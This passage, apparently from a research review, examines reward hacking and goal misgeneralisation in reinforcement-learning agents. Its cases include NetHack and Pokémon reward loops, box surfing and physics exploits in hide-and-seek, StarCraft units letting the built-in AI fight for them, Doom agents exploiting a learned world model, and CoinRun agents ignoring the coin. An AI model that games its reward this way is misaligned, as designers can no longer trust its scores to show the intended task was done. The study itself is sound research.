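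According to *Playing NetHack with LLMs* (2024), the winner, AutoAscend, stayed on the first level until its character reached experience level 8, then descended quickly. *NetHack is Hard to Hack* (2023) analysed 3,402 of its games and found that in a large group of them it spent a very long time on the first level and avoided going deeper. Two of the leading entries that used neural networks also seem to have kept to the first level, but one relied on handwritten rules to choose between its skills. The competition is therefore strong evidence that the score rewarded staying on the first level, but weaker evidence that agents discovered this strategy themselves. The same score led the agent trained by Klissarov and colleagues to hurry down the dungeon instead.

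Using the median gave the programmers another reason to be cautious. The game rotated through different characters, including weak ones such as tourists, and a few very high-scoring games with strong characters would hardly change the median. Staying near the surface protected the weak characters from dangerous monsters, but food was scarce there. The top handwritten program had fainted from hunger in 32% of its deaths, the most common circumstance. Its median score was 5,300, while winning games score at least 12,200 and average nearly 7 million. In theory an agent can score without limit on the first level, but these agents starved or died in other ways long before their scores became large.

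Hambro and colleagues suggested that future competitions record specific achievements. *BALROG* (2024) instead uses records of human games to estimate the chance of winning after reaching each dungeon level and each experience level. An agent's progress is the higher of the two estimates for the levels it reaches, so killing more rats helps only if it raises the character's experience level. *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (2026) reports this measure alongside the score because the two do not always agree.

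A better measure of progress doesn't change what an agent learns if training still uses the score. Matthews and colleagues trained their agents on a reward for revealing new parts of the map. Each level has a limited area, so an agent has to go deeper to keep earning this reward. Their best agent regularly explored both early branches of the dungeon. However, the agents they compared it with also trained on the map reward, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from abandoning the score.

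### Flowers and healing in Pokémon Red

An agent can also receive a reward repeatedly because the same place keeps looking different. For an early Pokémon Red agent, Peter Whidden wrote a program that stored shrunken images of the screens the agent had seen. When a screen differed enough from all the stored ones, the program rewarded the agent and stored that screen too. The agent soon left its starting room, but then stayed in a part of the first town with animated water, flowers and people walking around.

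Small movements can produce many screens. If the water and flowers each had four independent animation frames and three people could each stand in ten places, a single view would produce 4 × 4 × 10³ = 16,000 different screens. Whidden fixed the problem by requiring a larger difference before a screen counted as new, and the agent began to explore the rest of the map. This is one developer's account, without measurements. The fix may also make the program ignore small changes that matter, such as an item disappearing from the ground.

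Pleines, Addis and colleagues (2025), including Whidden, rewarded new locations instead of new images in *Pokémon Red via Reinforcement Learning*. The agent received 0.005 points the first time it reached each map coordinate in a game, so it could not earn extra points from flowers or from walking back and forth. Without this reward, agents hardly left the starting area. With a reward ten times larger, they explored almost exclusively and beat the first gym leader, an early boss, in only 4% of games. They visited about 3,300 coordinates per game, worth some 164 points, but earned only about 33 points from story events. Rewarding each location only once prevents endless loops, but the total reward can still be large enough to distract an agent from the goal.

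Another reward in the same experiment did let agents earn points repeatedly for the same event. Agents received 2.5 points for restoring a Pokémon from no health to full health, more than the 2 points for a story event, and lost nothing when a Pokémon was hurt. Agents that started with Bulbasaur, which can drain health from its opponents, learned to fight wild Zubats, which can do the same. These nearly endless battles led to about 399 healings per game, compared with 23 for skilled human players. None of the agents reached Cerulean City, the site of the second gym.

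Pleines and colleagues removed the healing reward, which had encouraged a useless loop in the Bulbasaur agents, and 26% of those agents' games then reached the city. Agents that started with Squirtle had mostly avoided the loop, and the reward had encouraged them to visit the centres that heal Pokémon, which was useful. Without it, they almost stopped going, and their success rate against the second gym leader fell from 27% to 7%, although results varied widely between training runs.

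Early agents in *PokeRL* (Mudireddy and Patibandla, 2026) paced between two tiles to collect small rewards for movement. The researchers added penalties for visiting a tile more than three times and for repeating patterns of button presses. The share of games they classified as loops then fell from 41.2% to 4.7%. However, they defined a loop using the same tile counts and pattern detector as the penalties, so the drop shows that agents avoided the penalised behaviour but not how much further they got in the game.

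### Bonuses that cancel out around a loop

There is a more general way to reward progress without rewarding repetition. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a lecture on a paper of the same name, illustrates the problem with an agent that Randløv and Alstrøm trained in 1998 to ride a bicycle. They rewarded it for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away, and it rode around its starting point in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

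Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced such failures to the form of the bonus. In their alternative, called potential-based shaping, the designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which is usually higher for states closer to success. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives the ordinary reward plus a bonus of

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

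Moving forward usually earns a bonus, and moving back loses it. Over two steps, from s₀ through s₁ to s₂, the discounted bonuses add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] = γ²Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₀).

The two terms containing Φ(s₁) cancel. On a longer path, all the intermediate terms cancel in the same way, so the sum after n steps is γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀). If the game continues indefinitely, with γ below 1 and bounded potentials, the first term shrinks to zero and leaves −Φ(s₀). This amount depends only on where the agent started, so it changes the value of every policy equally and cannot change which policy is best.

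A loop brings the agent back to s₀, so without discounting, the loop's total bonus is Φ(s₀) − Φ(s₀) = 0. With discounting, the loop may leave a small gain or loss, but it also delays all later bonuses, which exactly cancels that gain or loss. An agent that loops before continuing therefore ends up with the same total bonus as one that never loops.

Klassen gives an example without discounting in which each step costs 1 point and reaching the goal earns 100. If the designer adds 3 points for every step forward, a step forward and a step back together earn (−1 + 3) − 1 = 1 point, so an agent can earn more by repeating them forever than by reaching the goal. If the added reward is instead the change in a potential that rises by 3 with each step forward, stepping back also loses 3 points, and the pair earns (−1 + 3) + (−1 − 3) = −2.

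When a game can end in several different states, the leftover term γⁿΦ(sₙ) could favour one ending over another. Setting the potential of every ending to zero prevents this. The designer can choose the other potentials freely, since a poor choice may slow learning but doesn't change the best policy. Wiewiora (2011) explains this intuitively for learners that estimate the reward each action will lead to. Adding the bonuses affects their learning in the same way as using the potentials as their initial estimates, which experience can then correct.

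Ng and colleagues also proved that bonuses of any other form can make a worse policy look best unless the designer knows more about the task. (Multiplying all rewards by the same positive number is harmless.) Other bonuses may work well in a particular game, but they lack this general guarantee. The guarantee covers the best policy, which an agent with limited training may never find.

The method could repair two of the earlier cases. In StarCraft, the potential could be minus the enemies' total health and shields, so the agents would lose points whenever a shield recovered. In Pokémon Red, it could be 2.5 times the party's total health, with each Pokémon's health measured as a fraction of its maximum. Losing health would then lower the reward by about as much as healing raised it. Pleines and colleagues did not test this version, but by the theorem, the bonus could no longer make endless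 Zubat battles the best policy.

Potential-based shaping cannot correct a wrong base reward, which is the reward the designer adds bonuses to. If the 3 points per loop in the racing example are part of the base reward, looping is already the best policy, and shaping keeps it the best. For example, giving the starting state a potential of −100 adds 100 to both values, raising the loop's from 28.4 to 128.4 and the finish's from 18.3 to 118.3, so looping is still worth about 10 points more.

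The CoastRunners score has this flaw. A designer would first have to replace it with a reward for finishing the race. Progress around the course could then serve as a potential to help the agent learn. Shaping would not have fixed the hallucinated Oracle either, because the task's own reward did not distinguish it from the real one.

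## Simulated objects that allow unplanned uses

Potential-based shaping preserves the best policy for the game as the programmers built it. If a box in that game can also serve as a vehicle, the best policy may be to ride it. In such a case, the reward can be reasonable, and the designer's mistake is about what the objects allow. That mistake may go unnoticed until an agent happens to find the extra use.

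### Six rounds of hide-and-seek

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI (2019) trained two teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated arena. Each game has one to three hiders, one to three seekers, three to nine movable boxes and two ramps, and the walls and rooms change from game to game. An agent can move by applying force to itself, grab an object close in front of it, and lock an object in place so that only its own team can unlock it. A game lasts 240 steps. For the first 96, the seekers cannot move and neither team scores. At each later step, the hiders gain a point if all of them are out of the seekers' sight and lose a point if a seeker sees any of them. The seekers' score is the reverse.

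The agents earn no points for touching objects and get no hint of what the objects are for. They receive the positions, speeds and sizes of the things in view, and some distance readings.

At first the seekers chased and the hiders ran. After about 25 million games, the hiders began to push boxes together or against walls and lock them to make a shelter. After another 75 million games, the seekers learned to drag a ramp to the shelter and jump in. The hiders needed only 10 million more to learn to drag the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them there before building.

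The researchers believed that no new strategies would appear after the hiders learned to lock the ramps. But after about 380 million games in total, the seekers started bringing a box to one of the locked ramps. A seeker climbed the ramp, stepped onto the box, rode it across the arena to the shelter and jumped inside. The researchers called this box surfing. It was possible because a locked ramp can't be moved but can still be climbed. According to Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools*, the hiders responded after 458 million games by locking the boxes as well.

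Surfing appeared some 270 million games after the hiders had learned to lock the ramps away. The researchers' own expectations would have justified stopping training at that point, and a team that did so could have published the arena without knowing that agents could ride its boxes. The behaviour was also hard to spot in the statistics. Baker and colleagues tracked how far the boxes moved in each game, and surfing raised that figure only slightly.

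### Why the box carries its rider

In the hide-and-seek simulator, an agent can drive a box forward while standing on it. The "move" action applies a force directly to the agent's body, whether or not the agent is on the ground, and nothing receives an equal push in the other direction. If the agent grabs the box underneath it, the simulator binds the two together, and a force F accelerates both at roughly F/(m + M), minus the effect of friction, where m is the agent's mass and M is the box's. A real person couldn't drive a box forward by walking on it, because their feet would push the box backwards exactly as hard as the box pushed them forwards, leaving no net push on the two together.

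This shortcut does no harm on the floor, because an agent that slides under its own force moves much like one that walks. It causes problems only when the agent is standing on something it can hold. The obvious fix, letting agents push themselves only while they touch the floor, would end surfing but would also strand them halfway up a ramp.

In the reported experiment, the hiders partly countered surfing by locking boxes during the preparation time. Teams of two locked 25% more boxes than a lone hider did, and teams of three locked 36% more, but small teams often ran out of time before locking them all. The hiders' reward kept falling even after they discovered this defence.

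### Runaway hiders and vanishing ramps

Other exploits involved the edge of the arena. Dharna and colleagues write that the earliest versions had no boundary, so the hiders grabbed a wall and ran away behind it forever, and always won. In the 2019 paper, the hiders shielded themselves with boxes, and Packt Hub, a technology site that summarised OpenAI's announcement at the time, adds that this happened "in rare cases". The older accounts are probably more accurate. Every game included at least three elongated boxes, which may be why the later account describes a box as a wall.

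The researchers enclosed the arena and took 10 points from any agent that strayed too far outside an 18-metre square. Since a hidden team earns one point per step, one penalty cancels ten steps of successful hiding. This did not stop objects from leaving. Hiders found that if they pushed a ramp into a corner at the right angle, a fault in the physics engine made it pass through the wall, out of the seekers' reach. Seekers found that running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle launched them upwards. The published accounts give no specific repair for either trick in the main arena. In a simpler, single-room arena, the researchers did penalise agents for taking objects outside, which removes the reason to push a ramp through the wall but leaves the faulty collision in place.

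OpenAI's post says that the six main strategies included some "we did not know our environment supported". The designers had written every rule of this world but had not worked out all the ways the rules could interact.

In another experiment, Baker and colleagues scattered 50 pieces of food in the middle of a walled area. Three hiders had to protect it from two seekers, who again had to stand still at the start. The researchers hoped the hiders would build a large fort around the food. Instead, the hiders pushed the motionless seekers into a corner and walled them in with long boxes, without relying on faulty physics.

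By default, the hiders lost points for being close to the outer wall after the preparation time, so they built the trap and got out. When the researchers removed this penalty, the hiders learned the trick in half the time, and one of them stayed in the trap with the seekers. When the penalty applied from the start, the hiders took twice as long and learned to stand nearer the centre and push the seekers away with a long box. The seekers ended up in the corner in all three setups.

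### StarCraft units that let the game fight for them

Agents can also put a piece of the game's software to unplanned use. In the StarCraft battles where agents farmed enemy shields, the game's built-in AI controls the enemy. Jakob Foerster, who helped create the challenge, told Dharna and colleagues about early experiments in which the reward rose steadily and training seemed to be going well. When the team watched the battles, they saw that the units had learned to run out of the area where the training software controlled them. Control then passed back to the built-in AI, a competent player, which won the battles for them. The team changed how the boundary worked so that the built-in AI could no longer take control of the units.

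This account is one researcher's recollection and includes no figures. Foerster says these experiments used no reward shaping, so agents earned no points for damage and had no reason to farm shields. The reward correctly reflected who won, but it did not depend on who did the fighting, because the designers assumed that only the learning agents could fight.

Game engines made for people contain many conveniences that help the player. In ordinary StarCraft II, an idle unit automatically fights back when attacked. *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* reports that the designers gave the learning side copies of the normal units with this response switched off. Otherwise, an agent could have won some fights by standing still, and a researcher might have mistaken the automatic response for a learned tactic.

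### A Doom player that put out fireballs

People wrote the simulators in all these cases, but a neural network can also learn to simulate a game. Such a network, called a world model, trains on recordings of the game and predicts what will happen after each action. An agent can then practise on these predictions, which often takes fewer resources than running the game itself.

In *World Models* (2018), Ha and Schmidhuber used a scene from the shooting game Doom in which monsters across a room throw fireballs that the player must dodge. The score is the number of steps the player survives, up to 2,100. They recorded 10,000 games of random play, trained a world model on them, and then trained a controller with only 1,088 adjustable numbers entirely inside that model.

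In early experiments, the controller found a way of moving that kept the monsters from ever shooting in some games. When a fireball did begin to form, the controller moved in a way that made it disappear. The real game does not work this way. The model had learned from random play, so its predictions were unreliable for movements that random play seldom produces, and the controller found movements where the errors helped it. The controller also had the unusual advantage of receiving the model's internal state as an input, which Ha and Schmidhuber compare to giving a player access to the game engine's memory.

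To fix this, they made the imagined game less predictable using a setting called temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into each prediction. They trained controllers at five temperatures and tested each controller in the real game, with these average scores.

| Temperature | Score in the learned model | Score in the real game |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
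| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

Random play scores about 210 in the real game, so the two controllers that looked almost perfect in the model had learned nothing useful. At the 0.10 setting, the controller didn't need a trick, because the model's monsters never fired, whatever the player did. More randomness made the model's errors harder to exploit, but too much made the imagined game too hard to learn from. A researcher relying on the scores in the left-hand column would have chosen the worst setting. Finding the best one required the real game, which someone training in a learned model may be trying to avoid.

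### Do newer learned simulators have the same weakness?

World models have improved greatly since then. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) describes Dreamer 4, which trains a Minecraft agent inside a model learned largely from recorded video and actions. It also notes that when an agent trains this way, errors build up along the paths the agent chooses. SIMA 2 faces the same risk when it practices in worlds generated by Genie 3.

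Robotics provides the more direct recent evidence. *WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shows a case in which the world model predicts a successful grasp, but the same actions fail to pick up the object in reality. In this system, another network classifies the predicted images as success or failure. It can classify them correctly and still reward a failure, because the predicted grasp never happened. If training relies on such predictions, the robot learns whatever movements lead the model to predict success, which is also why the fireballs went out in the earlier example.

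Jiang and colleagues built a steadier model that always uses the first image of the scene as a reference. They also started many practice runs close to the difficult moment in a task, so the model had fewer steps in which to go wrong. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time has an 82% chance of a faultless run over 20 steps, but only 13% over 200. Partway through, they collected new recordings from the improved robot policy and retrained the model on them, because the changed policy reaches situations the old recordings don't cover.

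They tested their method on four sets of simulated handling tasks, starting from a policy trained on very few demonstrations that succeeded 40.5% of the time. An earlier method that also trained in a learned model, but without these safeguards, raised the success rate to 50.9%, while theirs raised it to 69.5%. On the set with the longest tasks, the earlier method did not improve on the starting 13.8%, while theirs reached 35.8%. Learned simulators are therefore useful even when they are flawed, at least for short tasks. But the two methods also used different world models, so it is unclear how much of the gap came from stopping exploits and how much from better predictions in general.

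A mathematical result suggests that better models will reduce the problem without ending it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a model exploitable if there are two policies, A and B, for which

J_real(A) > J_real(B) but J_model(B) > J_model(A),

where J is the average discounted reward that a policy earns, in reality or in the model. Suppose that dodging fireballs survives for 1,100 steps in both the real game and the model, while extinguishing them survives for 2,000 steps in the model and 200 in the game. The model then ranks the two policies the wrong way round, and an agent that trains in it will prefer the wrong one.

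The paper proves that such reversals are essentially unavoidable when an agent can vary its action probabilities freely. The argument is roughly that if a small change to the policy raises the reward in the model but lowers it in reality, the model ranks the old and new policies in the wrong order. Apart from trivial cases, such as a model in which every policy scores the same, a model can avoid this everywhere only if it ranks all policies exactly as reality does. Restricting the agent to a short list of policies does not guarantee that reversals are avoided either. For a fixed list, there is nearly always an imperfect reward function that never reverses the ranking, but the paper gives a counterexample to the equivalent claim for world models.

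The theorem shows that reversed pairs exist, but not that training will find them or that they will do much harm. The paper's looser definition, which tolerates small discrepancies, is more useful in practice. The researchers use it to derive a planning horizon short enough to be safe. Jiang and colleagues' shorter practice runs follow a similar logic. Another approach is to detect when a model is becoming unreliable. *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (2026), which builds on Dreamer 4, derives warning signals from the model's own workings. It also notes that researchers have paid relatively little attention to where in a run such models fail.

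### Inventive use and misuse

The same search produced both ramp climbing and box surfing. Both spread through the seekers' play because they led to more sightings of hiders, though the reward specified neither. Baker and colleagues present surfing in their results as the fifth of six strategies and as evidence that competition can produce sophisticated tool use. In their discussion, however, they group it with the runaway hiders as a way of exploiting an inaccuracy in the simulation, one of the "unwanted behaviors" that better environments should exclude.

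Krakovna and colleagues place all such surprises on a spectrum, from Move 37, which the program AlphaGo played in 2016 to the astonishment of Go experts, to the robot that flipped a block instead of stacking it. They say there is no objective way to tell the two kinds apart. Two walking robots illustrate the difficulty. Krakovna and colleagues' list of failures includes a simulated robot that hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. Dharna and colleagues describe a humanoid, trained by Batra and colleagues in 2024, that fell over and glided along on its hips with its feet almost never touching the floor. Batra's team considered this very similar slide a discovery, because they had deliberately removed the rule that ends an attempt when the robot falls in order to see what other ways of moving existed.

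People who see the hide-and-seek exploits as creative can point out that the seekers combined a ramp, a box and a quirk of their own movement to defeat a defence that the researchers had thought final. Baker told Quanta Magazine that nobody had expected surfing to happen, "but it was exciting when it did". Sceptics reply that finding a trick in one arena is a narrow achievement. In the same article, the roboticist Marc Toussaint asks whether such work aims to fit agents to one niche or to enable them to handle situations they have never met.

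Baker and colleagues' own tests give the sceptics some support. They retrained the hide-and-seek agents on five new tasks with the same kinds of objects. The agents did somewhat better than agents starting from scratch on three of them, but learned to build a shelter around a post slightly more slowly, even though they had already built an enormous number of shelters. The researchers suspect that the skill was too entangled with the rest of the game to be reused. This weakens the claim that the agents understood boxes in any general way. It doesn't weaken the creative reading, which requires only that surfing was new to the people who built the arena.

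The opposing view is that an exploit reveals a missing constraint, since, as Dharna and colleagues argue, an agent has to follow only the rules that somebody has programmed. Krakovna and colleagues call the underlying problem a "failure of abstraction", meaning that the designer's simplified picture of the world left out something that mattered. They argue that this problem will persist outside simulators. For example, the designers of a system that directs traffic might assume, without considering the question, that the road network's software has no security holes.

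But the same lack of constraints also produced the ramps and the forts. A designer who forbade every unplanned use would have got little besides chasing and running away. Constraints also prevent only the uses that somebody has thought of. Dharna and colleagues accept this tension and want systems that "transcend our expectations without escaping our intentions".

One practical test is whether the behaviour would still work in the setting the designer cares about. Climbing a ramp would work for a real robot but surfing would not, and the fireball trick failed as soon as Ha and Schmidhuber ran it in the real game. This test resolves much of the disagreement, but not every case. The StarCraft units did win, and they could keep winning the same way in the ordinary game. Their behaviour was a failure only because the researchers wanted to study how learning agents fight. Pushing an opponent into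 a corner and boxing them in would also work in a playground, although most children would call it cheating. Baker and colleagues had hoped the agents would build a fort, but they reported trapping the opponent as an "extremely efficient and effective strategy".

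## Agents that learn to pursue the wrong object

The agents that surfed on boxes collected the reward their designers had set. In goal misgeneralisation, by contrast, agents miss much of a correct reward because they learned in training to pursue something else. An agent learns only from the situations it meets in training, where two different objects, or an object and a place, may lead to reward equally well.

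### A tool that became a goal

In the maze of keys and chests, Langosco and colleagues rewarded their agent only for opening chests and trained it with twice as many chests as keys. In a maze with four keys and eight chests, the agent can open at most four chests, so the keys limit its reward. An agent that heads for every key and opens chests as it comes across them will earn nearly all the available reward.

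The test mazes had the opposite proportions, with eight keys and four chests. Half the keys were useless, but the agent still went out of its way to collect all of them before opening the last chest. Occasionally it went after the keys in its own inventory, which the game displays in the top right corner, and spent the rest of the game trying to reach them. In those cases the agent made a grounding error as well as pursuing the wrong goal, because it treated a picture of keys it already had as keys it could still pick up.

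Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agent may have learned to collect keys because keys give it something to aim for more often than chests do. The penalty for hoarding is also small. They used a discount factor of 0.999, so if four useless keys delay the last chest by 40 steps, that chest's reward still keeps 0.999⁴⁰, or about 96%, of its value. Unless the agent runs out of time, even a maze with spare keys would only weakly discourage hoarding.

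*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar case with shields. An agent gained a point for each apple it collected and lost one whenever a monster caught it. Shields earned nothing, but if a monster ran into an agent with a shield, both the monster and the shield disappeared. One agent trained in games of only 25 steps, when monsters were almost always around, and then played games of 200 steps. After the first 25 steps it had often destroyed every monster, which put it in a situation it had rarely met in training. Shields were then useless, but it kept collecting them at the expense of apples.

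The agent could have learned the right goal from training, since it earned points for apples and never for shields. But an agent that always put shields first would also have done well in such short games, so training did little to rule that goal out. Language-model agents may start with a similar bias, since *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) conjectures that they have learned to associate keys with progress in games.

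Saying that an agent has the wrong goal needs some justification, because an agent that is simply lost also misses chests. Langosco and colleagues proposed a test that compares two explanations of the agent's path, τ. One assumes that the agent was heading for some goal and averages over many possible goals, which gives the path a probability p_agent(τ). The other assumes that the agent was a simple device with fixed reactions to whatever was in front of it, which gives p_device(τ). Their definition of goal misgeneralisation requires low reward and, on average,

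p_agent(τ) > p_device(τ).

In a small grid, the test put the probability of goal-directed behaviour at 99.99% for artificial paths that led straight to the place where the goal used to be, and at about 7% for artificial paths that mostly wandered at random. The test is hard to use in a real game because someone must first decide which goals are plausible and the calculation soon becomes too large.

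### The coin at the end of the level

The wrong goal can also be a place or a direction. In CoinRun, a platform game, the agent starts on the left, gets past monsters and other obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on 100,000 levels, but the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. When they moved the coin to random positions, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. In another experiment, an agent controlling a mouse in a maze had always found cheese in the upper right corner, and it kept going to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere.

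The CoinRun agent learned by a common method that trains two parts together, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates the reward still to come. Training uses the critic's estimate to judge whether the actor's choices turned out better or worse than expected. Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's estimates for 950 images from different parts of the levels, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference.

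Langosco and colleagues then made the end wall permeable. The agent kept moving right through the wall all 114 times it got there. If the actor had learned to seek the states that the critic rated most highly, the agent would have stopped at the wall or come back to it. The actor had learned to move right, the critic had learned to value the wall, and neither had learned to value the coin. Using the critic's estimates to predict what the agent would do in a new level would therefore give the wrong answer. Langosco and colleagues add that an actor might pursue the wrong goal even if its critic had learned the correct values.

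The agent may not have distinguished the coin from the scenery. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) let a CoinRun agent hand control to an expert agent one step at a time. They trained separate networks, on levels with randomly placed coins, to decide when to ask the expert for help. A network given the screen image asked on 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. A network given only the first agent's internal representation of the screen asked less often with the coin present (6.1%) than without it (13.4%), and tended to ask near ledges.

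Trinh and colleagues take this as a sign that the agent's internal state does not represent the coin. The evidence is indirect, because many coins lay on ledges, and the second network might have learned to use ledges more easily than a weak representation of the coin. But their explanation makes sense, because the coin in training was always where the agent was already going, so recognising it would not have earned more reward.

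### A yellow gem or a red line

Langosco and colleagues also ran a test in which the agent could not rely on position. They trained it to reach a yellow diagonal line placed at random in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. Excluding cases where it had to cross the red line to reach the gem, the agent chose the gem 89% of the time (n = 102). This is a failure only if the designer wanted the agent to seek lines rather than yellow objects, and the training reward was the same for both goals.

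Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 1,000 agents to test whether the agent cared more about colour than shape. They found that the display partly explained its behaviour. The game shrinks its image from 512 × 512 pixels to 64 × 64 before passing it to the agent, which made lines invisible about half the time but gems only about a fifth of the time. When the researchers redrew the objects and used a small maze in which the agent could see both shapes, most agents still preferred the gem to the red line.

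The larger cause seems to be how computers store colour. The agent receives each image as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue. Yellow is a mixture of red and green, so against a black background the objects appear in different grids.

| Object | Red grid | Green grid | Blue grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow line (the training goal) | visible | visible | invisible |
| Yellow gem | visible | visible | invisible |
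| Red line | visible | invisible | invisible |
| Green line | invisible | visible | invisible |

An agent can find the yellow line in training by using the red grid, the green grid or both. One that relies on the green grid cannot see a red line, so it goes to the gem. It can see both a green line and the gem, and may choose the line. When Ramanauskas and Şimşek replaced the red line with a green one, many agents preferred the line, while others still chose the gem. These agents differed only in the random seed, which set the network's initial weights and the training mazes.

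The grids only partly explain the agents' preferences. Among agents trained on black backgrounds, the preference between red and green lines accounted for 56% of the variation in how they chose between the gem and the red line. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the gem, which suggests it had learned something about shape. In a separate group of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one was both highly capable and strongly inclined to choose a white gem over a yellow line. A researcher who trains only one agent may therefore observe preferences that result from the random seed.

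### Predicting preferences from training

Brown and Young (2026) studied such preferences more systematically in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. The objects were crosses, diamonds, pluses and rings in black, red or blue. They trained 12 agents to reach a single object and 96 to reach one object and then a second. They tested all 108 agents on 276 pairs of objects, including some with a new colour or shape, and recorded which object each agent reached first in 100 games per pair.

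Each agent ranked the objects fairly consistently. Brown and Young gave every object a score, similar to a chess player's rating, so that the difference between two scores predicts which object the agent will choose. Scores fitted to three quarters of an agent's pairs predicted its more frequent choice in 89.73% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties. Because the scores come from watching the trained agent choose, this figure does not measure how well one can predict an agent's preferences from its training.

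Shape generally influenced the agents' choices more than colour did. The cross was the strongest feature, and black, the colour of the maze walls, was the weakest. But an agent trained on red diamonds strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds.

Agents also kept pursuing goals from earlier training. An agent trained first on blue diamonds and then on red crosses still pursued blue objects and diamonds, although neither feature was rewarded in the second stage. When the two goals shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the agent's preference for that feature, and the agent learned less about the new one. For example, an agent trained on a red object of another shape before red crosses learned to value crosses much less than an agent trained only on red crosses.

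To predict preferences from training alone, Brown and Young developed a method called latent policy gradients. It replaces the agent's 4.8 million weights with ten numbers, w, and simulates how training would change them. A list of zeros and ones, φ, records an object's colour and shape. A fixed table, S, which is the same for all agents, describes how strongly the network responds to each feature and how much it confuses one feature with another. The value of an object is then

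v = φ · Sw,

and the predicted chance that the agent reaches the object when it is alone in the maze is eᵛ/(1 + eᵛ).

Simulated training on a goal g changes w in the direction that raises the goal's value, until that value reaches 1/τ. The constant τ keeps the model from predicting perfect performance. If all values start at zero, training on g gives another object h the value

v(h) = (1/τ) · (φₕ · SSᵀφ_g) / (φ_g · SSᵀφ_g).

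The fraction measures how similar the two objects are from the network's point of view. With the constants that Brown and Young fitted, an agent trained on red crosses would give a red cross a value of about 1.43, a blue cross 0.90 and a red ring 0.35. If it has to choose between a blue cross and a red ring, the model predicts that it will go to the blue cross in about 63% of the games in which it reaches either. (The full model starts from slightly negative values, so its own predictions would differ a little.)

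The same equations explain why early goals matter. After training on red diamonds, a red cross already has a value of about 0.60 because it is red. A second stage of training on red crosses needs to add only 0.83 to reach 1.43, and some of that goes to red again, so the cross shape gains less value than it would without the first stage. Nothing in the simulated training erases the value of diamonds if no diamonds appear in the second stage. Psychologists have described a similar effect in animals, which learn little about a new signal if a familiar one already predicts the food.

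Brown and Young tested the method on 298 agents, including some that had trained with a second, unrewarded object in the maze. It predicted the preferred object in 87.71% of clear cases, or 79.03% excluding games in which the agent reached neither object. A version that used only the last training stage scored 77.28% and 71.69%. A version that used both stages but ignored their order almost matched the full method, at 87.10%, so the order of training made little difference on average. These percentages are for agents that were also used to fit the constants, but the method's main measure of error hardly changed when the researchers held out a quarter of the training histories.

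These agents followed shape, whereas those in the earlier maze seemed to follow colour. One likely reason is that these agents could see the shapes properly. Brown and Young drew each square of the maze with 16 × 16 pixels. The mazes of Langosco and colleagues were up to 25 squares across in an image 64 pixels wide, so each square in the largest mazes was less than three pixels wide, hardly enough to distinguish a gem from a line. Resolution cannot fully explain the difference, though, because most agents in the simplified maze also chose the yellow gem over the red line. The colours and networks also differed, and Brown and Young trained only one agent for each training history. Neither result supports a general rule about whether agents prefer colour or shape.

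### Simpler games, worse scores

Besides going to the wrong object, an agent can learn to use the wrong object as a guide. In the Atari game Pong, the opponent's paddle follows the ball, so its height is usually a good clue to the ball's height. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that had learned to rely on this clue. Maps of the pixels that influenced such an agent highlighted the ball and both paddles, so the agent appeared to be following the ball. Its reliance on the opponent's paddle became clear only when researchers hid the opponent or changed how it moved, and the agent's performance dropped.

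Delfosse and colleagues made many such changes by editing the game's memory while it ran. Their collection, HackAtari, contains more than 200 variations of Atari games, most of them meant to be no harder than the original. In one version of Pong, the opponent's paddle stands still after it has returned the ball. In a version of Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, the cars stop moving.

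The researchers also recruited about 130 people online, let them practise one of 15 games for 10 to 15 minutes, and tested them on the original and a variation. People clearly improved on 13 of the games and did worse on two, while the trained agents got worse on most. IMPALA held up best of the standard agents, but it lost more than half its performance on 10 of the 15 games. Its average over a larger set of variations was still above the human benchmark.

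Some agents received a list of objects and their positions instead of raw pixels. Changing the colours hardly affected them, but most changes to the gameplay still caused large drops in performance. One type, which used readable decision trees, lost less than 30% of its performance on nine games. Correct object labels therefore help, but an agent told which object is the paddle can still rely on the paddle when it should follow the ball.

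Delfosse and colleagues describe these agents as misaligned, but a lower score alone does not show that an agent competently pursued another goal. The Pong agent may still be trying to return the ball but misjudging where it is. In Kangaroo, the player is a mother kangaroo who has to reach her joey, and the researchers object that agents put killing enemies ahead of the rescue. But the game awards points for punching enemies, so the reward encouraged this behavior. HackAtari is better evidence that agents depend on unintended clues than that they have unintended goals. Each of its agents was a network that had learned a single game from scratch, so the results provide little evidence about agents that start with broad knowledge.

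### Training levels that separate the goals

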